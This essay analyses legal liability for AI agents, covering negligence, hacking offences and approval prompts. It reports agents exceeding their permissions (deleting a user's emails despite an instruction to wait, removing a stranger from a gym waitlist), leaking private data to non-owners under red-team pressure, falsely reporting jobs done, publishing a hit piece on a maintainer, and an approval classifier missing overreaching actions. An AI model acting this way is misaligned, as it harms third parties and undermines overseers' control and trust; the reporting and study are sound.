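An agent that reads email or chat messages may act on text from people other than the person who granted it access. Grantors may overlook this risk because they tend to think about what they will ask the agent to do. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test of six OpenClaw agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 or the openly available Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of a command line on their own virtual machines. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail.

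In the first of the eleven main case studies, a researcher sent a made-up password to Ash, an agent she did not own, and asked it to keep the password secret. She later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for that and offered to reset the whole email account instead. After she approved this twice, Ash wiped its own email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall. The email with the password was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

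Other researchers obtained private information. One invented an urgent problem and persuaded Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that researcher, and then the text of nine of them. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number contained in an email, but when asked for the full email, it supplied the number and bank details with the rest of the text. Some agents also turned short requests into background processes with no end point, then reported that the job was done.

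The agents resisted some attempts. Two of them rejected an email in which a researcher, posing as their owner, claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked the story by asking the owner on Discord, using an account that the impostor would have controlled if the story had been true.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. One failure was enough to show a weakness, and the agents had far more freedom than a careful company would give them. The results are therefore little help in estimating how likely a leak is on an ordinary day. But given these results, someone who connects a similar agent to a private mailbox and lets anyone write to it would find it hard to call a leak unforeseeable.

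Shapira and colleagues found that agents "do not reliably behave as if they are accountable to" their owners, and tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent or had written most recently. Many people assume that the owner is responsible for the agent, and the report's discussion of accountability starts from that assumption. For Ash's email reset, the report lists five candidates for blame: the researcher who asked for it, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers who allowed unrestricted commands, and the company that trained the model. It does not choose between them, and suggests that in some such cases no single person can reasonably be held responsible.

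A negligence claim does not require the victim to find a single culprit, because a court can decide that several people were careless. If Jarvis had leaked a real customer's bank details, the customer could argue that the owner should have kept strangers from instructing an agent that could read those details. The owner could control who was able to reach the agent and which emails it could open, though not what the strangers wrote.

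### Learned Hand's test

People don't have to take every possible precaution against a foreseeable harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, Judge Learned Hand proposed a way to decide which precautions they must take. In January 1944, a tug company's workers accidentally set a barge loose while the employee who should have been watching it was ashore. The barge drifted and sank with its cargo of flour. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless.

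Hand compared three quantities. *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Someone who fails to take the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours and so had to bear part of the loss. His formula is correct as written if the precaution removes the risk completely. If the precaution only reduces the risk, *P* should be the reduction in probability.

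The following figures are invented. A company has given an agent a token that opens its whole hosting account. There is a 1% chance each year that the agent will use the token to cause a $200,000 loss. An engineer could replace the token with a narrower one for $200, which would cut the chance to 0.1%.

- Expected yearly loss with the broad token: 1% × $200,000 = $2,000
- Expected yearly loss with the narrow token: 0.1% × $200,000 = $200
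- Expected loss prevented: $2,000 − $200 = $1,800

The precaution costs $200 and prevents $1,800 of expected loss in the first year alone, so the company is negligent if it does not take it. The test would not require the company to also pay an engineer $5,000 a year to check every command, because even if that removed the remaining 0.1% risk, it would prevent at most $200 of expected loss a year.

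In practice, nobody knows that the chance is 1%, and the laboratory's 19.2% can't be used instead. The test can still be useful because a rough judgement is often enough. If the possible loss is $200,000, a $200 precaution is worth taking when it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by more than 0.1 percentage points, and a company can form a view on whether it does without knowing the exact risk.

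The result also depends on whose losses are counted. If $180,000 of the $200,000 would fall on the company's customers and only $20,000 on the company itself, narrowing the token would save the company an expected $180 a year. A company that considered only its own interests might therefore decline to spend the $200. Hand's test also counts the customers' losses, which is much of the reason for having it.

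Some costs and losses are hard to express in money. Herbosch applies the test to AI agents and points out that close supervision can use up the time the agent was supposed to save. That lost time counts towards *B*. Where nobody can usefully check an agent's work, Herbosch would look instead at whether it was reasonable to use the agent, and to keep using it after problems appeared. The test may also favour using an agent, since a person who does a job badly by hand could be careless for refusing a safer tool.

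### Precautions that a court might expect

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and risk containment over efficiency. The table lists some of the main precautions and shows how each would enter Hand's calculation. The agencies do not list separate backups, but these follow from the advice on reversibility.

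| Precaution | What the grantor does | What it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Gives the agent only the files and operations that its task needs | The chance of harm and its size |
| Expiring credentials | Issues a key that stops working when the job ends | The chance of harm |
| Separate backups | Keeps copies that the agent's credentials cannot delete | The size of the loss |
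| Confirmation | Requires a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse | The chance of harm |
| Monitoring and a stop control | Logs what the agent does, sends alerts and can halt it | The size of the loss |

The guidance illustrates least privilege with an agent that installs security updates and has permission to change files across a company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting evidence of network traffic with a permission it didn't need for installing updates.

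Permissions that were sensible at first can become too broad. In another of the agencies' examples, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then approve payments. Expiring credentials help because somebody has to renew the access and may notice that the agent no longer needs it. They also make forgotten keys less dangerous, since an agent has far less opportunity to misuse a key that expires after an hour than one that still works after a year in a file.

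Backups can limit the damage from a bad command to a few hours of lost work, though they don't make the command any less likely. They have to be stored where the credential that could destroy the original data doesn't give access to them.

Approving every action would take a person a lot of time, so the agencies recommend requiring approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that wrongly decides to delete a record could also wrongly decide that the deletion doesn't need approval.

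In a notice on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added advice on live monitoring, alerts and ways to halt an agent. Yue had to run to her computer to stop her agent, so a stop button should work from wherever the user is likely to be. But it adds little protection if an agent can delete a database in nine seconds.

A victim's lawyer could show the guidance to a jury as evidence of what careful organisations do, even though it is not law and states that it is not legal advice. A company that had ignored all of it would find that hard to defend. But the guidance also recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already go well beyond that, and a court might hesitate to call them all negligent. The list of recommendations is also very long, and includes cryptographic checks that a firm with five employees could hardly carry out. Hand's test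 is a reasonable way to choose among them. It would usually require narrowing a token's permissions, but might not require a second team of agents to check the first.

### Private users and companies

The law requires private individuals, like companies, to take the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances, but using an agent at home is a different circumstance from using one at a company. A hosting company's engineer can restrict a token's permissions in an hour, while a retired teacher who wants help with email may not know what a token is and would need days to learn. In Hand's terms, the same precaution is a much greater burden for the teacher. The possible loss is also usually smaller, since the teacher does not hold thousands of other people's records.

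The Australian authorities draw a similar distinction. On 11 August, after an agent had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review and approve what they do. It told organisations that develop software to check users' identities and scan the software for weaknesses. The advice to individuals requires almost no technical knowledge. A court could reasonably expect a private user to think carefully before giving an agent the password to a bank account, even if it would not expect them to set up expiring credentials.

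Lack of expertise also limits how well a private user can supervise. Herbosch notes that people without training in a field may have to rely on the system's own explanation of what it did. That explanation can be wrong. Shapira and colleagues found agents reporting success when they had not done the job. The user can still check the result, for example by opening the mailbox to see whether the emails are there.

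Being a private user is not a complete excuse, however. A software engineer who runs an agent at home knows more than the teacher, and a court could take that into account. Someone who uses an agent to manage a flat they rent out, or to trade on behalf of friends, creates risks for others more like those a business creates. A plumber with one employee may be no better at computer security than the teacher, but has customers' addresses and perhaps their door codes. It makes more sense to ask what the person knew, what the access could do to others and how hard it would have been to limit than to ask whether they had registered a company.

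Private users often have little control over which permissions a service offers. An email service may let customers give an agent access to all of a mailbox or none of it. A user who wants the agent only to sort newsletters can then follow the principle of least privilege only by going without the agent or setting up a separate mailbox for newsletters. A separate mailbox is easy enough to set up that a careful user might be expected to try it. But if a service has millions of customers, adding a narrower permission once would probably take far less effort than having each of them find a way around the broad one.

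## When an AI agent enters someone else's computer system without permission

People can be negligent about a danger they never thought of, but they can rarely be guilty of a serious crime because of it. This makes it hard to find anyone guilty when an AI agent breaks into a computer system while doing a routine task.

### The gym waiting list

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that an AI agent had interfered with a Melbourne gym's booking system. Its user, whom the ABC called Andrew, found booking his morning workouts a chore. According to a retelling in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, he asked his OpenClaw agent to do it for him. The agent found a way around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months in advance.

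Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him up. The booking software did not properly check who was allowed to change a reservation. The agent removed the person at the top of the list, then told Andrew that this was a test and that he was now third. He asked it to undo the removal, and it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back." Andrew later used the agent to write to the software's provider about the flaw.

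Nearly all of this comes from Andrew. He works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and Information Age notes that many people doubted his story for that reason. He also appears to have taken down his blog post about the incident, and an archived copy lacks some of the details in the ABC's report. The Australian Signals Directorate issued a warning the next day, but the warning relied on the ABC's report, so it does little to confirm the story.

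Even if the story is true, a lot depends on what Andrew asked for. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked the agent to move him up the list. Information Age reports that he asked whether it could, which might have been only a question. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* describes an agent "given only the goal of securing a spot". That may fairly describe the early bookings, but the agent removed the stranger only after Andrew's second message.

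### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The person who lost a place could sue Andrew for carelessness without proving that he meant harm, though few people would go to court over a missed class. A prosecutor would normally have to prove that he had a guilty state of mind at the time, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. People act with intention if they mean to bring about a result, and with knowledge if they are aware of the relevant fact, such as that they have no permission. They are reckless if they realise there is a substantial risk and take it without good reason. The landlord who never tried the heating login may have been negligent, but was not reckless, because the risk never came to mind.

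Australia's federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, or an unauthorised change to it. The prosecutor must prove that the accused intended the access or change and knew it was unauthorised. A more serious offence, which carries up to ten years in prison, covers someone who causes a change they know is unauthorised and is reckless about whether it will make data unreliable or harder to access. English law has a similar knowledge requirement. A user who only suspects that an agent might enter a system without permission has therefore probably committed neither offence, even though many people would call that user reckless.

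A defence lawyer could also point to the flaw in the gym's software. The first offence protects only data behind some form of access control, and the system apparently had no working control on other people's reservations. This argument is weaker if members had to log in before they could change anything, and it doesn't help against the more serious charge, which isn't limited to restricted data.

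Proving guilt can be much easier when a human does the same kind of thing. Travel Weekly's *Travel agent busted for hacking rival's systems* describes a travel agent in Hobart who pleaded guilty to 48 counts of unauthorised access for entering a competitor's booking system while the two firms were fighting for business. Someone who does that 48 times would struggle to claim it was an accident. If Andrew had employed a human assistant who deliberately removed a stranger from the list, the police could have charged the assistant, whatever Andrew had intended. With an AI agent, they can charge only Andrew or one of the companies involved.

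### Finding a guilty person

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a hypothetical case in which a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through online job platforms to register a company and organise meetings. Weeks later, the user is shocked to discover it. The user never intended a crime, and the developer didn't foresee this one. The hired workers are guilty only if they knew what they were part of, or perhaps if they deliberately avoided finding out.

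This difficulty doesn't arise when the user intends the crime. The hackers who tricked Anthropic's Claude into attacking about thirty organisations in 2025 are as guilty as if they had used any other tool. People who use an unwitting human to commit a crime are guilty too. In an old English case that the paper retells, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders, not his wife, was guilty of murdering the child, because she didn't know about the poison. This rule, known as innocent agency, transfers guilt from the person who carried out the act to the person who planned it. It doesn't help to prosecute someone like Andrew unless he planned the removal.

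An agent might also commit a larger crime than the one the user planned. The paper suggests that the user would be guilty of the larger crime if it was of the same kind and the user foresaw that it might happen. That suggestion relies on a 1984 decision that the UK Supreme Court rejected in 2016, when it held that foresight is only evidence of intention. Australia's High Court kept a version of the older rule later that year. But the rule applies to people who agree to commit a crime together, and software can't legally make such an agreement.

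The paper counts 20 outcomes across five scenarios, with four parties in each: the user, the agent, the developer and the hired workers. It finds the party clearly liable in one outcome and not liable in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on what the party knew or intended. These figures make the problem look worse than it is. Five of the nine outcomes without liability are for the AI agent itself, counted once per scenario. A victim who wants justice also needs only one guilty person in a scenario, and in one of the five the user is plainly guilty.

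The paper proposes several new laws to fill the gap:

- **Strict liability for users.** Users could be guilty without intent if the danger was common knowledge. This could cover Andrew, but it would also allow the state to convict people who asked for a gym class and had no idea that anything had gone wrong.
- **An offence of bypassing safeguards.** This would punish users who knowingly trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. It would not have applied to Andrew, who by his own account did nothing of the kind.
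- **Corporate intent.** A court could infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as Australian courts have begun to do in other areas of law. A developer with no serious safety testing could then be guilty of recklessness, even if no individual manager was.

The paper argues that without liability there is no deterrent, which is unjust to victims. That is a good reason to make somebody pay damages, but a weaker reason to make somebody a criminal, because civil claims can also encourage users and developers to take more care. Legislators who still wanted a new offence could require proof that the user saw clear signs of trouble and carried on, which would spare people who simply trusted a popular product.

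### Whose permission counts

Most hacking offences depend on whether the access was unauthorised, so a court must decide who could authorise it. A tenant can lend a friend the key to a flat, but that doesn't entitle the friend to enter the flat next door, even if its lock is broken. Similarly, Andrew could lend the agent his gym login and let it book classes that he was entitled to book, but only the gym or the person who held a place could authorise the agent to cancel a stranger's booking.

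A missing check in the software doesn't amount to permission from the gym, just as a shopkeeper who forgets to lock the door hasn't invited customers in at night. In Information Age, Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University says that the AI did not create the flaw but found it faster than a human would. That is still a fair criticism of the people who built the booking system.

The user might fare better under American law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who used a valid login to search a database for private gain had not committed the federal hacking offence of exceeding authorised access, because that part of the database was open to him, whatever his reasons. Andrew's lawyer could argue that the booking system likewise left other people's reservations open to every member. But the officer was entitled to look up the records,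 while no gym member was entitled to remove another member's reservation.

It's harder to decide whose permission counts when the agent stays within the user's own account but the system's owner doesn't want agents there. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting over this in court since November 2025.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can log into a customer's Amazon account, search for products and buy them. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud because Comet did not disclose when an agent was shopping and Perplexity refused to stop when asked.

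Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a website's owner can shut out another company even if users have willingly shared their logins with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under this decision, a company that keeps accessing the site after receiving a letter telling it to stop does so without authorisation. On 9 March 2026, a district court in California followed the same approach and temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon accounts. It reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, so the customers' consent was not enough.

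The Ninth Circuit paused that order within days and overturned it on 4 August. To win under the federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The court decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. It described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person.

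But that doesn't by itself clear Perplexity, because the statute also treats a company as a person. The rest of the argument depends on how the Assistant works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Comet runs on the customer's computer. The Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and the customer's browser then communicates with Amazon. Since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, the court concluded that it was the customer who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

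This makes the result depend on technical details that Amazon's customers may never notice. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the outcome could have been different if Perplexity had exercised more control over the agent or if its servers had communicated directly with Amazon's. Two shoppers could therefore ask different companies' agents for the same pair of shoes, and only one of them might count as the one accessing Amazon. This makes some sense, because a company that runs the whole process on its own computers usually has more control over what happens.

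The court did not decide whether a customer's permission can override Amazon's ban, because its decision about who had accessed the site was enough to defeat Amazon's request. It also left open claims based on contract or negligence, and considered only whether Amazon was likely to win, not the final outcome. *Power Ventures* is still law, so the district court's view of permission could matter again if a company's own servers entered the site.

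### What the ruling means for users

If the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, the customer might also be the one who breaks the law. McCarthy explains that the judges worried Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an agent, so they relied partly on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret unclear criminal statutes in favour of the accused. But the ruling doesn't clearly protect those shoppers. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against Perplexity's users.

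Goldman also points to a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG continued to help them by relaying their requests. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ticketmaster might have had to sue the brokers instead. Goldman suspects an agent's provider becomes legally responsible once it gives users enough help, but says nobody yet knows how much help that takes.

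Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon says Perplexity's own servers contradicted what it had told the judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If that dispute concerns how the Assistant reaches Amazon, it could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling.

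Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, that weekend. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violate Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison supports Amazon's right to refuse, but breaking a website's conditions is normally a breach of contract, not a crime. A shopper who ignored the message would be more likely to lose their Amazon account than to be prosecuted.

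The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would suggest that Andrew accessed the gym's booking system, using OpenClaw as a tool. OpenClaw runs on its user's own computer, so there may be no company server to treat as the one accessing the system, as Amazon wanted to treat Perplexity's. An Australian court would not have to follow this reasoning, but it might reach the same result more easily, because the Australian offences apply to anyone who causes unauthorised access. A person causes it if their conduct substantially contributes to it, as Andrew's request may well have done. He could still be innocent, because causing the access is only part of the offence.

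### Three versions of Andrew's request

If Andrew had asked only for a booking, and the agent had removed a stranger's reservation to get him one, he would almost certainly have committed no crime. He wanted something the gym offers every member, and he would have had no reason to think the agent would take it from somebody else. Anyone who has read about agents exceeding their instructions knows that this one might misbehave somehow, but that does not amount to knowing that it will change a stranger's reservation without permission. His position would be worse if the same agent had done this before.

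In the second version, which is closer to what happened, Andrew asks the agent to move him up the waiting list. A prosecutor could argue that he must have expected the agent to interfere with other people's places, because nobody can move up a waiting list unless somebody else leaves it or moves down. But Andrew might have thought that the agent would write to the gym, look for a priority membership or watch for cancellations. The request alone would probably not be enough to prove that he knew the agent would use unauthorised means. "Move me up, and I don't care how" would be much stronger evidence, because a jury might conclude from it that he knew what was likely to happen and preferred not to hear about it. The question "Can you move me up?" would be weaker evidence, especially if he expected only an answer.

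AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber security organisation, describes Andrew as a technology professional, so he might find it harder than most people to persuade a jury that he had no idea what an agent could do. His job still wouldn't prove what he was thinking when he typed the request.

In the third version, Andrew learns that the agent has got around the gym's booking limits, and he lets it carry on. Finding out afterwards can't make him guilty of the first breach, because he needed a guilty state of mind when it happened. But if he then gives the agent another task that it can complete only in the same way, a prosecutor has good evidence of knowledge and intention.

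It's less clear what happens if Andrew only watches. Criminal courts are reluctant to punish people for doing nothing, but they sometimes make an exception for someone with the power to stop a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites a 1907 English case about a man in the passenger seat of a car, and argues that a developer is not in that position when a user gives an agent a task. A user who is watching the agent and can switch it off seems much closer to the passenger. But the passenger was guilty of helping a driver commit an offence, and an AI agent can't commit one. So a prosecutor would have to argue that Andrew himself was causing the access by leaving the agent running.

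The real case may partly fit this third version. The agent had already reserved classes months ahead when Andrew asked about the waiting list, and he could presumably see the dates. If he knew that the gym did not allow such early bookings, he had some warning that the agent would break the gym's rules. But he could have thought the dates were a software quirk, and booking too early had not yet harmed anyone else's reservation. He also tried to restore the stranger's place and reported the incident to the software provider, which suggests that he had not wanted the stranger removed. If he kept the early bookings after learning how the agent had obtained them, a prosecutor would have a stronger argument about those bookings than about the waiting list.

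## Broad permissions, approval prompts and actions nobody reviewed

Andrew's agent removed a stranger from the gym's waiting list, and he found out only afterwards. Developers can make an agent stop before a step like this and show an approval prompt, which describes the step and lets the user allow or refuse it. If Andrew had clicked "allow" under the words "Remove the first person on the waiting list?", he could hardly have denied knowing what the agent was about to do. But many prompts are much less clear, and people answer a lot of them without much thought.

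### What a click can cover

A user can approve one action, approve a class of actions in advance, or switch approval prompts off. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allows all three. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default setting, in which the agent asked for approval before every command and file change. Users who found this tiresome could click "don't ask again" or write an allow-rule, which lets the agent run any command that matches a pattern. They could also skip all the prompts with an option Anthropic named "dangerously-skip-permissions".

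| What the person does | What they decide | What they can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Approves one action | This step may go ahead as the prompt describes it | Effects they understood, or would have understood by reading with reasonable care |
| Approves a class in advance | Nobody needs to check steps of this type | Harm they could expect from any step of this type |
| Switches prompts off | The agent may use all its access without asking | Harm they could expect from this agent with this access |

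A broader approval makes a person answerable for more possible actions, while they know less about each one. They may not realize how broad the approval is. Someone who is tired of approving small Python programs one at a time might allow every command that begins with "python". But a Python program can delete files, send messages and run other commands, so this rule allows almost anything.

Approval is informed if the person understood the act, could refuse it and had time to judge. Suppose the landlord's heating agent had asked "Turn off unit 14?", and unit 14 was the heater in the grower's greenhouse next door. According to the landlord's manual, the login worked only for the apartment block, and the landlord clicked "allow". The landlord agreed to turn off a heater, but did not knowingly agree to turn off the grower's. If the prompt had read "Turn off unit 14 (greenhouse)?", the click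 would be good evidence of carelessness, even if the landlord hadn't read to the end, but weaker evidence of a crime that requires knowledge. The landlord could not consent on the grower's behalf in either case.

An employee who can click "no" on an approval prompt may still be unable to refuse in practice, because a manager complains about every delay or because the agent tries the same thing another way after a refusal. Time pressure also limits review. A prompt waits indefinitely, but someone with two hundred to answer in a day will spend only seconds on each.

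People also disagree about how far an earlier approval or request extends. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (versions of code that people had worked on separately). The agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

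In Anthropic's auto mode, a second AI model (a classifier) allows or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. A court reviewing a log of approvals could easily make the same mistake.

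### What the approval figures show

In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, users accepted 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The 97% figure does not show that anyone was inattentive, because a careful user would approve 97 of every 100 requests if that many were harmless and useful. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they are willing to say no. But a plan is easier to understand than a command, and users may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, not because it is dangerous.

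A better test is to show people something they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them a coding job in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but 110 commands got past both the tester and the classifier.

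The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with people getting tired of prompts, but part of the drop may have another explanation. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when the dangerous prompt would appear. If that depended on elapsed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would tend to be the ones who clicked fastest.

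The study is fairly strong evidence that approval prompts alone protect people poorly. It is weaker evidence that engineers miss 86% of dangerous commands at work, because the testers had no customers or code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing prompts with its own classifier, so it had an interest in prompts doing badly.

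Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work in which a mistake does serious harm.

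Many users have stopped seeing most prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for commands, and 62% had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. These figures are better evidence that people find prompts a nuisance than the 97% figure is, but they don't show what the agents could access. Switching prompts off is much safer on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it than on one that holds credentials for a customer database.

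Some users who stop approving each step keep watching the agent. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on an Anthropic report from February, records that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among the most experienced users. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the report, includes Anthropic's caution that some of the shift toward automatic approval may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit an existing preference. Experienced users may be replacing many small checks with general supervision. That could work well when the agent spends an hour writing a program, but not when it can delete something in seconds.

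### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, a Meta director, required her OpenClaw agent to wait for her approval before acting. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) quotes her instruction as "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent deleted more than 200 of her emails anyway.

Yue had reserved the decision for herself, but only by asking the model to wait. The software apparently dropped her rule when it compressed the model's input. That would not have removed a real approval prompt, which is built into the program that carries out the deletion and blocks it until a person clicks.

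Her attempts to stop the agent from her phone had the same weakness. They were only more messages, as Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* recounts, and the agent kept deleting until she shut down every process on her computer. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent afterwards wrote "I violated it. You're right to be upset" and promised that it would not happen again. That promise was also only a message, so the software could lose it in the same way.

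Yue therefore did not consent to any of the deletions. But she chose to connect the agent to a mailbox where it could delete emails, although it only needed to read them to make a list of suggestions. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* attributed the loss in its headline to a "rookie error". That criticism seems a little harsh for most users, who would assume that software will wait if it accepts an instruction to wait. It is fairer when applied to Yue, whose job is to study how AI systems depart from what people want. The lost emails were her own. If they had belonged to a client, the client could reasonably have complained that she gave the agent more access than it needed.

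### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The coding agent that Yao discusses, which attacked a software maintainer in the same month, harmed someone who had never agreed to deal with it. The maintainer was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps decide which changes to accept to matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language. *The AI agent that bit back*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, explains that the project had just started requiring every contribution to have a human contact who could take responsibility for it, in response to a flood of poor AI-generated code.

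The agent, which ran on OpenClaw under the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a change without such a person, and Shambaugh rejected it. A post of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* describes its tone as outrage at Shambaugh's supposed hypocrisy, insecurity and prejudice. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

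The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. In the account that Shambaugh reproduces in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to work on code, answer comments and blog frequently. When it reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". By this account, the operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. After complaints came in, the operator told the agent, "you should act more professional", and left it running until six days after the post appeared.

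The operator had therefore approved answering comments and writing blog posts in general. It is hard to argue that this included consent to a personal attack, just as an employer who lets an assistant answer letters has not agreed to every insult the assistant might write. But the operator may still have been careless to decide that nobody needed to read the replies.

There is good evidence that the operator was careless. The file describing the agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God" and contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Push back when necessary". Its only firm rules were against being obnoxious and leaking private information, followed by "everything else is fair game". The file also invited the agent to rewrite it, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, because it contained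 none of the elaborate tricks usually needed to make a model behave badly. This makes a 1,100-word attack on a named person harder to predict, although some kind of quarrel was easy to predict because some of the agent's code would inevitably be rejected.

The operator had also taken precautions, but mostly to protect themselves. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. Someone who sets this up has thought about what an agent might do wrong. The operator could have protected other people by having the agent save its posts as drafts until someone had read them, which would have taken a few minutes a day.

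### How autonomous the agent was

All of this depends on the word of the anonymous operator, who has a reason to play down their own part. Before the operator appeared, 404 Media wrote in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that nobody could know whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a human posing as one. Gizmodo thought the evidence suggested that somebody had directed an agent to write exaggerated blog posts, which would make a careless individual responsible.

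Shambaugh later estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat. His main evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers share their code. He found that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The posts also contained obviously invented facts and appeared too quickly for someone to have researched and written them by hand.

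This is decent evidence that an AI system wrote the text and that the agent ran for long periods without supervision. It is weaker evidence about whether the operator sent the agent a short message at the crucial moment, because the GitHub activity would look much the same either way. Nobody outside has seen a log of the operator's messages.

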